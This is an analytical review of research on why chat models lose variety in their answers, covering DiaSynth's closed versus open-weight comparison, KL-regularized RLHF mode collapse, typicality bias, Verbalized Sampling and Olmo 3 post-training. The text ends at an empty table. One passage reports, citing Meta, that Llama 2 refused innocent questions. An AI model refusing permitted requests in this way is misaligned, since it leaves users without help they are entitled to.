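DiaSynth starts from a list of broad topics. A model splits each topic into subtopics and invents personas who might discuss each one. For book recommendations, it might invent a retired literature professor and a stay-at-home mother who wants titles to share with friends. DiaSynth discards subtopics and personas that are too similar to others, pairs the remaining personas within each subtopic, and has the model write one dialogue for each pair.

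Before writing, the model has to reason about ten characteristics of the conversation, such as the speakers' ages, their mood, how well they know each other and whether they agree. One covers fillers, pauses and slang. The prompt also includes example dialogues from either DialogSum, which Suresh and colleagues describe as formal and structured, or SAMSum, which they describe as casual.

They ran this process with GPT-4o and three open-weight chat models. Suresh and colleagues identify these in their preprint as Microsoft's Phi-3 mini (3.8 billion parameters), InternLM-2.5 (7.7 billion) and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. Every model received the same 16 topics, including pets, remote work and the stock market, and had to produce 6 subtopics per topic and 6 personas per subtopic. Six personas make 15 pairs, so a full run would contain

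16 topics × 6 subtopics × 15 pairs = 1,440 dialogues.

The actual sets contained between 1,035 and 1,410 dialogues. With DialogSum examples, GPT-4o's set was 95% complete and Llama 3's was 80% complete, so the scores don't cover quite the same range of conversations. Each model also generated its own subtopics and personas, so some differences between the dialogues could have arisen before the models started writing them.

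The experiment used low temperatures, 0.1 for subtopics and personas and 0.2 for dialogues. In the earlier "How was your" example, a temperature of 0.2 would make the model choose "day" more than 99% of the time. Most of the variety therefore had to come from changes in the subtopic and the personas, and Suresh and colleagues credited the "multi-stage generation pipeline" for it in the preprint. Each pair of personas got only one dialogue, so the experiment provides no data on diversity collapse, the loss of variety among answers to the same prompt.

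### What the scores show

The table compares Llama 3 with GPT-4o on the measures closest to the claim.

| Measure | Examples in the prompt | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTScore, diversity | DialogSum | 0.0430 | 0.0156 |
| GPTScore, diversity | SAMSum | 0.0655 | 0.0162 |
| FED, "diverse" | DialogSum | 0.9596 | 0.9423 |
| FED, "diverse" | SAMSum | 0.9712 | 0.9836 |
| G-Eval, naturalness (1 to 3) | DialogSum | 2.9988 | 3 |
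| G-Eval, naturalness (1 to 3) | SAMSum | 2.9971 | 2.9977 |
| ROUGE-L diversity | DialogSum | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L diversity | SAMSum | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The claim depends mostly on GPTScore, where GPT-4o came last of the four models on all ten criteria with both sets of examples. Suresh and colleagues found this surprising and thought it might need further research. Unlike the formula given earlier, their version of GPTScore asks a language model whether a dialogue meets a criterion and records the probability that it answers "Yes". Llama 3's diversity score of 0.0430 therefore means that the judge gave "Yes" a probability of about 4% for its dialogues, compared with under 2% for GPT-4o's. Llama 3's score was more than double GPT-4o's, but every model scored below 7% on every criterion.

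The coherence scores are even harder to believe. With DialogSum examples, GPTScore ranks Phi-3 first, followed by Llama 3, InternLM-2.5 and GPT-4o, while G-Eval ranks them in the reverse order. G-Eval gave GPT-4o's dialogues a perfect 3, but GPTScore put the probability of a "Yes" at 0.4%. At least one of these metrics must be measuring something other than coherence. It is probably GPTScore, since GPT-4o can certainly write a coherent conversation about pets.

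Another experiment in the same paper adds to the doubt. Suresh and colleagues removed the step in which the model reasons about the conversation, and tested the effect on Phi-3 with 8 topics. With DialogSum examples, Phi-3's GPTScore for diversity was 0.0303 with the step and 0.0120 without it. That ratio is almost as large as the one between Llama 3 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's scores in the main experiment are within 0.004 of Phi-3's scores without the reasoning step, on all ten criteria and with both sets of examples. It isn't clear why. GPT-4o may have made less use of the reasoning, or the judge may have reacted to some side effect of it. But Phi-3's training was the same in both runs, so a restriction in training can't have lowered its scores to GPT-4o's level.

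The FED results are mixed. Llama 3 led on "diverse" by 0.017 with DialogSum examples, and GPT-4o led by 0.012 with SAMSum examples. The metric hardly separates diversity from other qualities, since each model's score for "diverse" is within 0.012 of its score for "coherent". The open-weight models also differed far more from one another than Llama 3 did from GPT-4o. With DialogSum examples, InternLM-2.5 scored 0.8353, well below GPT-4o. If open weights led to more diverse dialogue, InternLM-2.5 should have benefited too.

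Suresh and colleagues also credit Llama 3 with greater flexibility, and they cite its GPTScore for likeability as evidence in its favor. But GPT-4o beat Llama 3 on FED's criteria for both flexibility and likeability, with either set of examples. They acknowledge GPT-4o's "clear advantage" on likeability in FED a few paragraphs before they cite the GPTScore result.

G-Eval is the only measure in the table that directly assesses naturalness. GPT-4o is ahead by 0.0012 and 0.0006 on a three-point scale, which is effectively a tie. Both models are at the ceiling, so the metric could not have shown even a large difference in human-likeness. Only Phi-3, an open-weight model, scored clearly lower, at about 2.7.

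ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. It appears to be the only measure in the experiment that compares the dialogues with one another, whereas FED and GPTScore rate them one at a time. Differences between dialogues matter most to a developer who wants a varied training set. All eight sets scored between 0.27 and 0.30, so closed and open-weight models were practically the same on this measure. However, ROUGE-L only detects shared wording, so it could miss dialogues that have similar content in different words.

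### Formal and casual conversation

Suresh and colleagues also claim, more narrowly, that GPT-4o is better at formal dialogue and Llama 3 at casual dialogue. They suggest that GPT-4o did worse with SAMSum examples because it doesn't adapt well to informal, spontaneous talk. But the FED scores they cite show the opposite. GPT-4o's coherence score rose from 0.9525 with DialogSum examples to 0.9939 with SAMSum examples, and with SAMSum examples it beat Llama 3 on all ten criteria.

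Swapped row labels would explain the contradiction, but the labels and numbers are the same in the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint, Suresh and colleagues describe GPT-4o as excelling on SAMSum, then explain a few sentences later why it does worse there. The published version keeps only the explanation. The labels could be wrong in both versions, but as printed, the FED scores count against the narrower claim.

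The summarization results support this view better. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned four small models to summarize dialogues, using each chat model's synthetic data in turn, and tested them on the real DialogSum and SAMSum data. Three metrics and four small models give 12 comparisons between GPT-4o's data and Llama 3's for each dataset. GPT-4o's data did better in 8 of 12 on DialogSum. On SAMSum, Llama 3's data did better in 9, with one tie.

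That pattern fits a difference between formal and casual dialogue, but many of the gaps are tiny, such as 0.6308 against 0.6302. Each chat model also wrote the summaries for its own dialogues, so the small models may have learned from better summaries rather than better conversations. In another test, Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned two small models to write replies. One did slightly better with GPT-4o's data and the other with Llama 3's.

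The basic statistics on dialogue length are the most interesting evidence that GPT-4o might be constrained, but Suresh and colleagues don't use them in their argument.

| Model | Turns per dialogue, DialogSum examples | Turns per dialogue, SAMSum examples | Tokens per turn, DialogSum examples | Tokens per turn, SAMSum examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 9.13 | 13.98 | 20.38 | 13.94 |
| InternLM-2.5 | 9.23 | 13.96 | 27.98 | 19.07 |
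| Llama 3 | 6.86 | 10.54 | 31.99 | 20.41 |
| GPT-4o | 15.16 | 15.43 | 15.96 | 13.53 |

When the examples changed from DialogSum to SAMSum, all three open-weight models wrote over 50% more turns per dialogue, while GPT-4o wrote only 2% more. GPT-4o's result is roughly what we would expect from a model that writes conversations to a fixed pattern.

GPT-4o may instead have changed little because it was already writing short, chatty turns. With DialogSum examples, its turns were half as long as Llama 3's, which doesn't suggest a stiff model that writes in paragraphs. Comparing these figures with the example dialogues would settle which explanation is right. If the DialogSum examples had about nine turns each, GPT-4o didn't follow them, and if they had about fifteen, the open-weight models didn't.

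### Llama 3's own post-training

The claim also assumes that open-weight models are trained with few restrictions, which is a poor description of Llama 3, the model that did best in the experiment. *Introducing Meta Llama 3* (Meta, 2024) describes post-training that combined supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and two forms of preference tuning, DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO). In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the developer trains it on the best one. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that developers often use for RLHF. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, the training used over 10 million human-annotated examples.

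Llama 3 also had safety tuning before Meta released its weights. Meta trained it on safe answers to risky prompts, then had people rate which of its answers were better and safer.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is more specific about formatting. Meta trained the models in six rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. For each prompt, the latest model typically generated 10 to 30 answers, and a reward model selected the best one for the training data. In later rounds, Meta added system prompts to steer these answers towards a "desirable tone, style, or formatting". It also filtered out data with too many emojis and exclamation marks, limited the share of answers with phrases such as "I'm sorry", and included tone and presentation in a quality score for ordinary English examples.

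All of these steps constrain the form of a model's answers, and Suresh and colleagues cite this paper as their source for Llama 3. Its results are for Llama 3.1, a slightly later release, so some of these steps may not apply to the model Suresh and colleagues tested. Even so, Meta's account is hard to reconcile with "minimal constraints on response formatting".

Meta's account does give the view some support. Meta reported that better post-training of Llama 3 had "increased diversity in model responses" and made false refusals much rarer, though it gave no figure for diversity. Developers had complained that the previous model, Llama 2, sometimes refused innocent questions. Meta gives "How do I kill a computer program?" as an example of a prompt that a model should answer. Llama 2 was also open-weight, so publishing the weights hadn't prevented excessive caution. Meta reduced the problem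 by training Llama 3 on examples that taught it to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones.

If Llama 3 does write more varied dialogue than GPT-4o, Meta's choice of training data is a better explanation than a lack of restrictions. Other companies might or might not make the same choice, whether their models are closed or open-weight.

### What the experiment cannot separate

GPT-4o was the only closed model in the experiment, so the results can't show whether a trait is common to closed models, common to OpenAI's models, or specific to GPT-4o. A second closed model from another company would have helped. An older GPT model would also have helped, because a difference between two closed models from the same company can't be due to whether the weights are open.

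Suresh and colleagues also didn't measure or vary any restriction. They could have counted refusals, full sentences or stock phrases in the dialogues, or told GPT-4o to write more loosely and checked whether its scores improved. Formatting habits, such as adding headings and bullet points, are an unlikely cause because the examples in the prompt showed every model how to lay out a dialogue. A trained preference for polite, complete sentences could still have affected the dialogues, but that is more a matter of register than formatting, and none of the scores isolates its effect.

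No people rated the dialogues for naturalness, so the evidence for the "human-like" claim comes entirely from automatic metrics. The claim depends heavily on one of these, GPTScore, but Suresh and colleagues don't name the model that produced the scores. This is a serious omission because a model may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. If the judge was a small open-weight model, for instance, it might have scored the small open-weight models in the comparison higher.

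### Later work on synthetic dialogue

*Beyond Individual Personas* (2026) and *Agentic Persona Control and Task State Tracking for Realistic User Simulation* (2026) both cite DiaSynth, but a citation alone adds no evidence for the claim about training. The pipeline can be useful even if the explanation for Llama 3's scores is wrong.

Some developers of synthetic dialogue have used closed models despite the advice to prefer open ones. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026) used Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash to create structured records, then switched to OpenAI's closed GPT-5-mini for the dialogues because it "writes better conversational text". This was a practical judgement between two closed models, so it provides little evidence of how an open-weight model would have done.

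*ToolFlow* (2024) contains a more direct comparison, though for dialogues in which an assistant calls software tools. Its developers drew sets of 4,000 dialogues from a larger collection written by the closed model GPT-4, and generated another 4,235 with the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. They then fine-tuned the same Llama model separately on GPT-4's dialogues and on Llama's. On a tool-calling benchmark, the model averaged 88.66 after training on GPT-4's dialogues and 86.42 after training on Llama's, a gap the developers didn't consider substantial. The benchmark tests whether a model calls the right tool, so it measures the dialogues' value as training data, not how natural they sound. *DialogueForge* (2025) does assess human-likeness, and it found that closed models generally produced the more realistic conversations.

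## The view that post-training narrows all chat models, open or closed

All four models in the *DiaSynth* experiment were chat models, so they had already gone through post-training. If post-training is the main cause of lost variety, the difference between GPT-4o and Llama 3 is small compared with the variety both had already lost.

Almost all the direct evidence comes from open-weight models, because makers of closed models rarely release the base versions. But the proposed causes are in training methods that makers of both kinds use.

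### Early comparisons of base and chat models

In a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, RLHF reduced variety in summarization, both among summaries of the same text and across summaries of different texts, on several measures of wording and meaning. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that RLHF made no meaningful difference when the models followed general instructions. So even the early evidence suggested that the loss of variety depends on the task.

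In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested models on picking random numbers, playing rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, and creative writing, all of which reward unpredictable output. Base models consistently did better than the chat models made from them. The chat models picked 7 too often, became almost fully predictable in some game situations, and wrote pleasant but less original text. Models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

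The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Murthy and colleagues (2025), along with Kirk and colleagues, for the finding that training a model towards a narrow set of preferred answers makes its answers less creative and less varied in meaning. More recent work tries to explain why.

### How training towards a reward narrows a model

In RLHF, a reward model gives every answer y a reward r(y). A chat model trained only to maximize this reward could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually a copy of the model from before this stage. For a single prompt, training tries to maximize

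average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over answers produced by the model being trained. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. β sets the weight of the penalty.

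The best possible π has a simple formula. Because r(y) equals β × ln(exp(r(y)/β)), the quantity to maximize is the same as

−β × average of ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))].

The product π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) doesn't add up to 1 over all answers, but dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a set of probabilities. If we call these π*, the expression becomes −β × KL(π ‖ π*) + β × ln Z. Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the maximum comes when π equals π*:

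π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

DPO aims for the same optimum. For two answers a and b to the same prompt, Z cancels out:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues point out that this kind of training turns small, linear differences in reward into exponential differences in probability. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward for one of them, a, is 0.5 higher.

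| β | How many times likelier a becomes than b | Share of a between the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 99.3% |

With β at 0.1, a developer who drew 16 answers would see b even once only about 10% of the time.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because the exponential is never zero and any answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. That is true in the strict sense, but an answer that falls from 50% to 0.7% is gone for most practical purposes. With β at 0.001, the value GX-Chen and colleagues use to illustrate a weak penalty, no one would ever see it.

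The reward gap can arise even if no rater disliked b. Reward models usually learn from pairwise ratings under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer a to b is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))). If 55% of raters prefer a, the gap is ln(55/45), or 0.20. With β at 0.1, that gap is enough to raise the model's probability of producing a from 50% to 88%, even without any rule about safety or formatting.

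When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. Equal rewards are common in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where every correct answer scores the same. If one correct method is much more likely than another in the reference model, the optimum keeps the same imbalance, whatever the value of β.

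Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training can widen the gap even between equally rewarded answers. They look at how probabilities change during training when the model simply maximizes its average reward. For answers i and j,

rate of change of ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i × A_i − p_j × A_j,

where p is an answer's current probability and A is the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Say a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time and wrong answers the remaining 40%. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.6 and A is 0.4 for both correct answers. The two products are 0.16 and 0.08, so the more common answer pulls further ahead, and its lead makes the next update more lopsided still.

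Sinha and colleagues call the eventual collapse unavoidable and say the KL penalty only opposes it. The equation also implies that the drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because the average reward approaches 1 and A approaches zero. How far a model collapses in a training run of realistic length therefore has to be measured. Olmo 3 allows a rough check because its reinforcement learning used no KL penalty.

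### Raters' preference for familiar text

The reward itself may also favour typical answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind NoveltyBench) bases this idea on psychological research. People tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. If raters do this when they compare answers, they will favour conventional answers even when a less conventional one is just as good, which the paper calls typicality bias.

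They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × ln π_ref(y),

where r_true is how good the answer really is, and ln π_ref(y) stands for how typical it is, since a base model gives high probabilities to familiar text. A positive α means that raters reward familiarity for its own sake. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

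Whenever α is positive, γ is above 1. Among equally good answers, only the power γ changes the base model's relative probabilities. For example, a base model might use three equally good story openings with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If γ is 3, cubing these gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing by their total gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. This has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of one third, though the user hasn't changed the temperature setting.

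To check that α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then calculated how probable each answer was under two base models. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 (both ±0.07).

This is good evidence that ratings favour typical text, but weaker evidence about why. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the more typical one may be easier to follow. The estimates also can't go directly into the formula for γ, because they come from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. So the bias probably sharpens the model's preferences, but by an unknown amount.

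By this argument, a model trained on human ratings will pick up the bias whether the company later publishes its weights or sells access through an API.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling as a remedy. If training pushes a model towards its most typical response, a request for one joke about coffee gets the most typical coffee joke, but the typical response to a request for five jokes with their probabilities is a range of jokes. In the system prompt, they ask the model to sample five possible responses at random from the full distribution and give the probability of each. In a variant, they ask only for responses with a probability below 0.10, which produces more unusual ones.

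In one test, models asked to name a single US state kept returning the same few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for states with probabilities, the probabilities it gave, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' relative frequencies in a large collection of training text. This suggests that post-training had left the model's knowledge of the wider distribution mostly intact.

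The main experiments covered closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. For poems, stories and jokes, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. Across the models, Verbalized Sampling raised mean embedding distance to 1.6–2.1 times the level for direct requests. When they asked directly for a story that begins "Without a goodbye", three answers in a row opened with a woman called Elara vanishing from a bed whose other side was cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

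People also rated pairs of answers, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list accounts for nearly all the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also casts doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of them when told to list up to 100 answers, but only 87% when it also had to give probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama covered 92% without probabilities and 94% with them. The method may often help mainly because it asks for many answers together.

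Verbalized Sampling also made simulated conversations more realistic. Zhang and colleagues used 200 dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to a charity. GPT-4.1 played the persuader, and various models played the potential donor, each with the persona of the original human participant. Verbalized Sampling brought the simulated donations closer to the real ones, and the simulated donors resisted or changed their minds more often. GPT-4.1 with Verbalized Sampling matched a small Llama model fine-tuned on the real dialogues. The simulated replies were still not fully natural, because they were harder to read than the human ones.

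Small models also improved more when their synthetic training data came from Verbalized Sampling. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths questions, and Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on each set. Average accuracy was 32.8% before fine-tuning, 30.6% after training on questions requested one at a time, and 36.1% after training on questions generated with Verbalized Sampling. A developer whose closed model is repetitive could therefore gain more by changing the prompt than by switching models.

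Larger models benefited more. On creative writing, variety increased 1.5 to 2 times as much for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for their smaller versions.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on Ai2's Tülu 3, whose base model is the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. The base model's variety score on poems was 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30% throughout post-training. An openly published training process was therefore enough to cause a severe loss of variety, though changing the prompt could still recover most of the variety.

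### Following Olmo 3 through post-training

Karouzos and colleagues trace the loss in much more detail, using 13 checkpoints (saved copies) of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One is the base model, three are stages of Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and three are the matching stages of Olmo 3 Instruct. The other six are from RL-Zero, an experimental line that Ai2 trained from the base model by reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

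The 15 tasks included summarization, coding, maths, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. Most had 500 prompts, and each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning from Think's outputs and compared only the final answers. The table shows the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level.

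| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | only stage | 93% |

Sampling settings don't explain these losses. Running the base model at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the recommended 1.0 lowered its score by only 11% on average, so the comparison, if anything, favors the chat models.

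Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning. All its example answers at that stage came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A model that learns to imitate two similar teachers will sound like them, so the reward formula isn't needed to explain the drop in variety.

The way Ai2 trained Instruct supports this explanation. Ai2 fine-tuned the Think model, which had already collapsed, on answers from a broader set of sources, and the resulting Instruct model regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. This doesn't quite prove that the broader data was responsible, because retraining a collapsed model might restore some variety even without broader data.

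DPO then reduced variety much more in Instruct, which had more variety left than Think. On one news summarization task, Instruct's mean distance fell from 0.223 to 0.075 in that step. Think and Instruct lost variety at different stages but ended with almost the same amount. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data influences when a model loses variety and how suddenly, but may not change how much remains at the end. That is a reasonable reading of the results, but a single model family of one size is too little evidence for a general rule.

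Results from the reinforcement learning stage give little support to the idea that variety inevitably collapses, at least over a normal training run. Without a KL penalty, Think's variety rose slightly and Instruct's fell slightly. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where Instruct lost 37 points of the base model's variety during this stage as it converged on one way of solving them.

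RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it had changed so little. On GSM8K, its versions got between 50% and 61% of answers right, close to the base model's 56% and far below Think's 93%. When a language model compared stories with the base model's, it chose those by Think and Instruct more than 97% of the time, but RL-Zero's only about half the time. None of RL-Zero's rewards was specifically for creative writing, so its stories stayed as varied as the base model's but did not improve.

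The answers lost variety mainly in meaning. The Vendi Score, which estimates how many of 16 answers are effectively different, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 across the 15 tasks, and from 6.9 to 2.6 for stories. Word variety (EAD) often rose, including for stories. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested topics, EAD rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in Think and 0.70 in Instruct, while embedding distance fell by more than three quarters in both.

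Part of that rise may come from base models' tendency to repeat themselves within a long answer. A chat model that avoids this repetition will use a wider range of words even if all its answers make the same point. Word variety fell on some tasks, including GSM8K and one of the three summarization tasks.

Karouzos and colleagues then tested whether Think was repetitive because it wrote out its reasoning. They started each reply with an empty reasoning section, so the model went straight to its answer. They report that this didn't restore variety on any task, and conclude that the loss of variety is in the model's weights and that users can't fix it when they run the model.

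Their own figures are less clear-cut, because removing the reasoning substantially increased variety on all three summarization tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, the mean distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also got worse. The share that a judge model preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 13%, so some of the new variety was probably poor summarizing. On the other 12 tasks, the score never rose by more than 0.05. Removing the reasoning is therefore a bad way to recover useful variety, but other changes to the prompt might still work. Tülu 3 had a similar collapse in its weights, and asking it for several answers at once still recovered much of the lost variety.

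### The same training on closed and open-weight models

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) come closer to a direct test of closed against open weights, because they applied the same supervised fine-tuning to OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 mini and the open-weight Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

The training data consisted of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six differences, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of the model towards each side. They then tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family life, topics they had left out of the training data.

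With supervised fine-tuning, all three models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions, even if they had leaned the other way at first. They also became harder to steer. Prompting a model to answer from the opposite point of view usually worked at the start, but as training continued, the model increasingly gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt asked for. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects. When the models had to write an answer in their own words, they could express the opposing view when prompted for longer into training, but this ability declined too.

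In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. It refused to follow the instruction in only a small share of them. Further training on only this identification task restored much of the lost steerability, and the model mostly kept its new default.

This limits what prompting can do. Verbalized Sampling works if a model can still produce less typical answers, and heavy enough training can remove that ability. The same problem would affect a user simulator told to play someone with unpopular opinions. But Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided, and they don't claim it represents commercial models, whose makers combine many goals. Their results show that closed and open-weight models can respond to the same pressure in the same way. Finding out how much pressure each company applies requires comparing the companies'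 models.

### Chat models with too much variety

Post-training doesn't always leave a model less varied than people. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small open-weight chat models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, with human answers to the same questions. They measured how often two independent answers match. If p(y) is the probability of answer y, the chance of a match is the sum of p(y)² over all answers, and the collision ratio is

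R = chance that two model answers match / chance that two human answers match.

An R of 1 means the model varies as much as people do, and an R of 2 means it offers half as many effective choices as people do. In the earlier example of story openings, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a 38% chance of a match. Typicality bias changes them to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, which raises the chance to 64%, so R is about 1.7.

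On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models clearly lacked variety, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. But on programming problems, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and both Qwen models varied more than the human programmers did.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned all four on human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming, ratios above and below 1 both moved towards 1. Small amounts of data could make the match with humans worse. Early in training, Qwen3.5-2B reached a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

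They also proved that the difference between the model's chance of a match and the human chance is at most the square root of the KL divergence between the human answers and the model's. A model that imitates a varied population closely enough must therefore also be varied. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't inherently narrow a model, but if the example answers are narrow, as they were for Olmo 3 Think, the model will be too.

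The evidence for excess variety is weaker than it looks. The human programs had all been accepted as correct, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so a weak model that failed in many different ways would score as highly diverse. The study also compared the models with people rather than with the base versions of Gemma and Qwen, so a model could have lost variety in post-training and still have more than the programmers. The result does rule out the stronger claim that every chat model is less varied than people at every task.

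Base models also fall somewhat short of human variety. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) gave three families of open models the first few tokens of passages from the models' training data and compared their continuations with the real ones. Even with ordinary random sampling, the effective number of different continuations was 8% to 12% lower than in the data. This gap is small next to the losses in Olmo 3, but the continuations were only two to four tokens long and the two scores aren't directly comparable.

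Changing the reward could also keep more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest raising the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives. At the optimum, two answers are equally likely if the rarer one's reward is higher by β × ln(ratio of their reference probabilities). If one good answer starts out nine times as likely as another and β is 0.1, a bonus of about 0.22 for the rarer answer makes them equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules. Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often the model currently gives that answer, which cancels the advantage of being common. Companies could use either method whether or not they publish their weights.

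### Whether the lost variety was useful

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), Lake, Choi and Durrett accept that chat models give more similar answers but question whether users lose anything. They argue that much of the missing variety was irrelevant or unhelpful text, and that chat models include much of the rest in longer answers. For example, if asked whether a city should ban cars from its centre, a base model may argue for the ban in one answer and against it in the next, while a chat model may give both sides every time. The chat model's answers score lower on diversity metrics because they are nearly identical, but each reader gets both arguments.

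Karouzos and colleagues tested part of this argument on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured variety among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. Removing errors couldn't explain any loss of variety that remained among the correct answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained. The share was 57% to 64% on maths and less than 10% on HumanEval, a coding test. They give 38% for MBPP, a second coding test, although the distances they list for it imply a figure closer to 60%.

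Lake and colleagues are therefore largely right about HumanEval, where most of the base model's variety consisted of programs that didn't work, but mostly wrong about IFEval, where the chat models stopped using many good answers. Narrowing can also do harm when the model's most frequent answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of Think's 16 answers scored lower than taking a single answer, because the model kept repeating the same mistake.

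These tests don't cover answers that combine several views, because most of the six tasks have a right answer or fixed requirements. The argument is persuasive for questions about public policy or health, where a low diversity score may overstate what readers lose. It doesn't work for stories, because one plot can't replace five different ones, and especially not for synthetic dialogue, because a simulated customer who sees both sides of every complaint is less realistic than one who is simply annoyed.

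## The view that the strongest closed models converse more naturally

The third explanation is that conversational skill affects naturalness more than any restriction in training does. To play a convincing person, a model has to remember which person it is playing, keep track of what both speakers have said, and know how an impatient customer or a bored student would put things. It can lose much of its variety and still do this well. If so, GPT-4o and its successors would sound more human than small open-weight models because they are more capable.

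On this view, closed models converse more naturally only because the most capable models have usually been closed, so an equally capable open-weight model should sound just as natural. The gap should also widen in long conversations and difficult roles, where weaker models lose track of the conversation or the role.

### Models that play the user

*DialogueForge*, a paper from ETH Zurich and the company Calvin Risk, supports this view most directly. It generated synthetic conversations between people and chatbots, each beginning with the opening of a real conversation. Of these openings, 413 came from a public collection called OASST1 and 1,002 from another called Chatbot Arena. One model then played the human user and GPT-4o mini played the chatbot, for at most 6 or 12 turns. Because the chatbot was always the same model, differences in the results should come from the model playing the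 user.

GPT-4o judged the conversations with the UniEval test. A conversation passes if GPT-4o doesn't suspect that an AI wrote the human side. The table shows pass rates for conversations that began with OASST1 openings.

| Model playing the user | Access | 6 turns | 12 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
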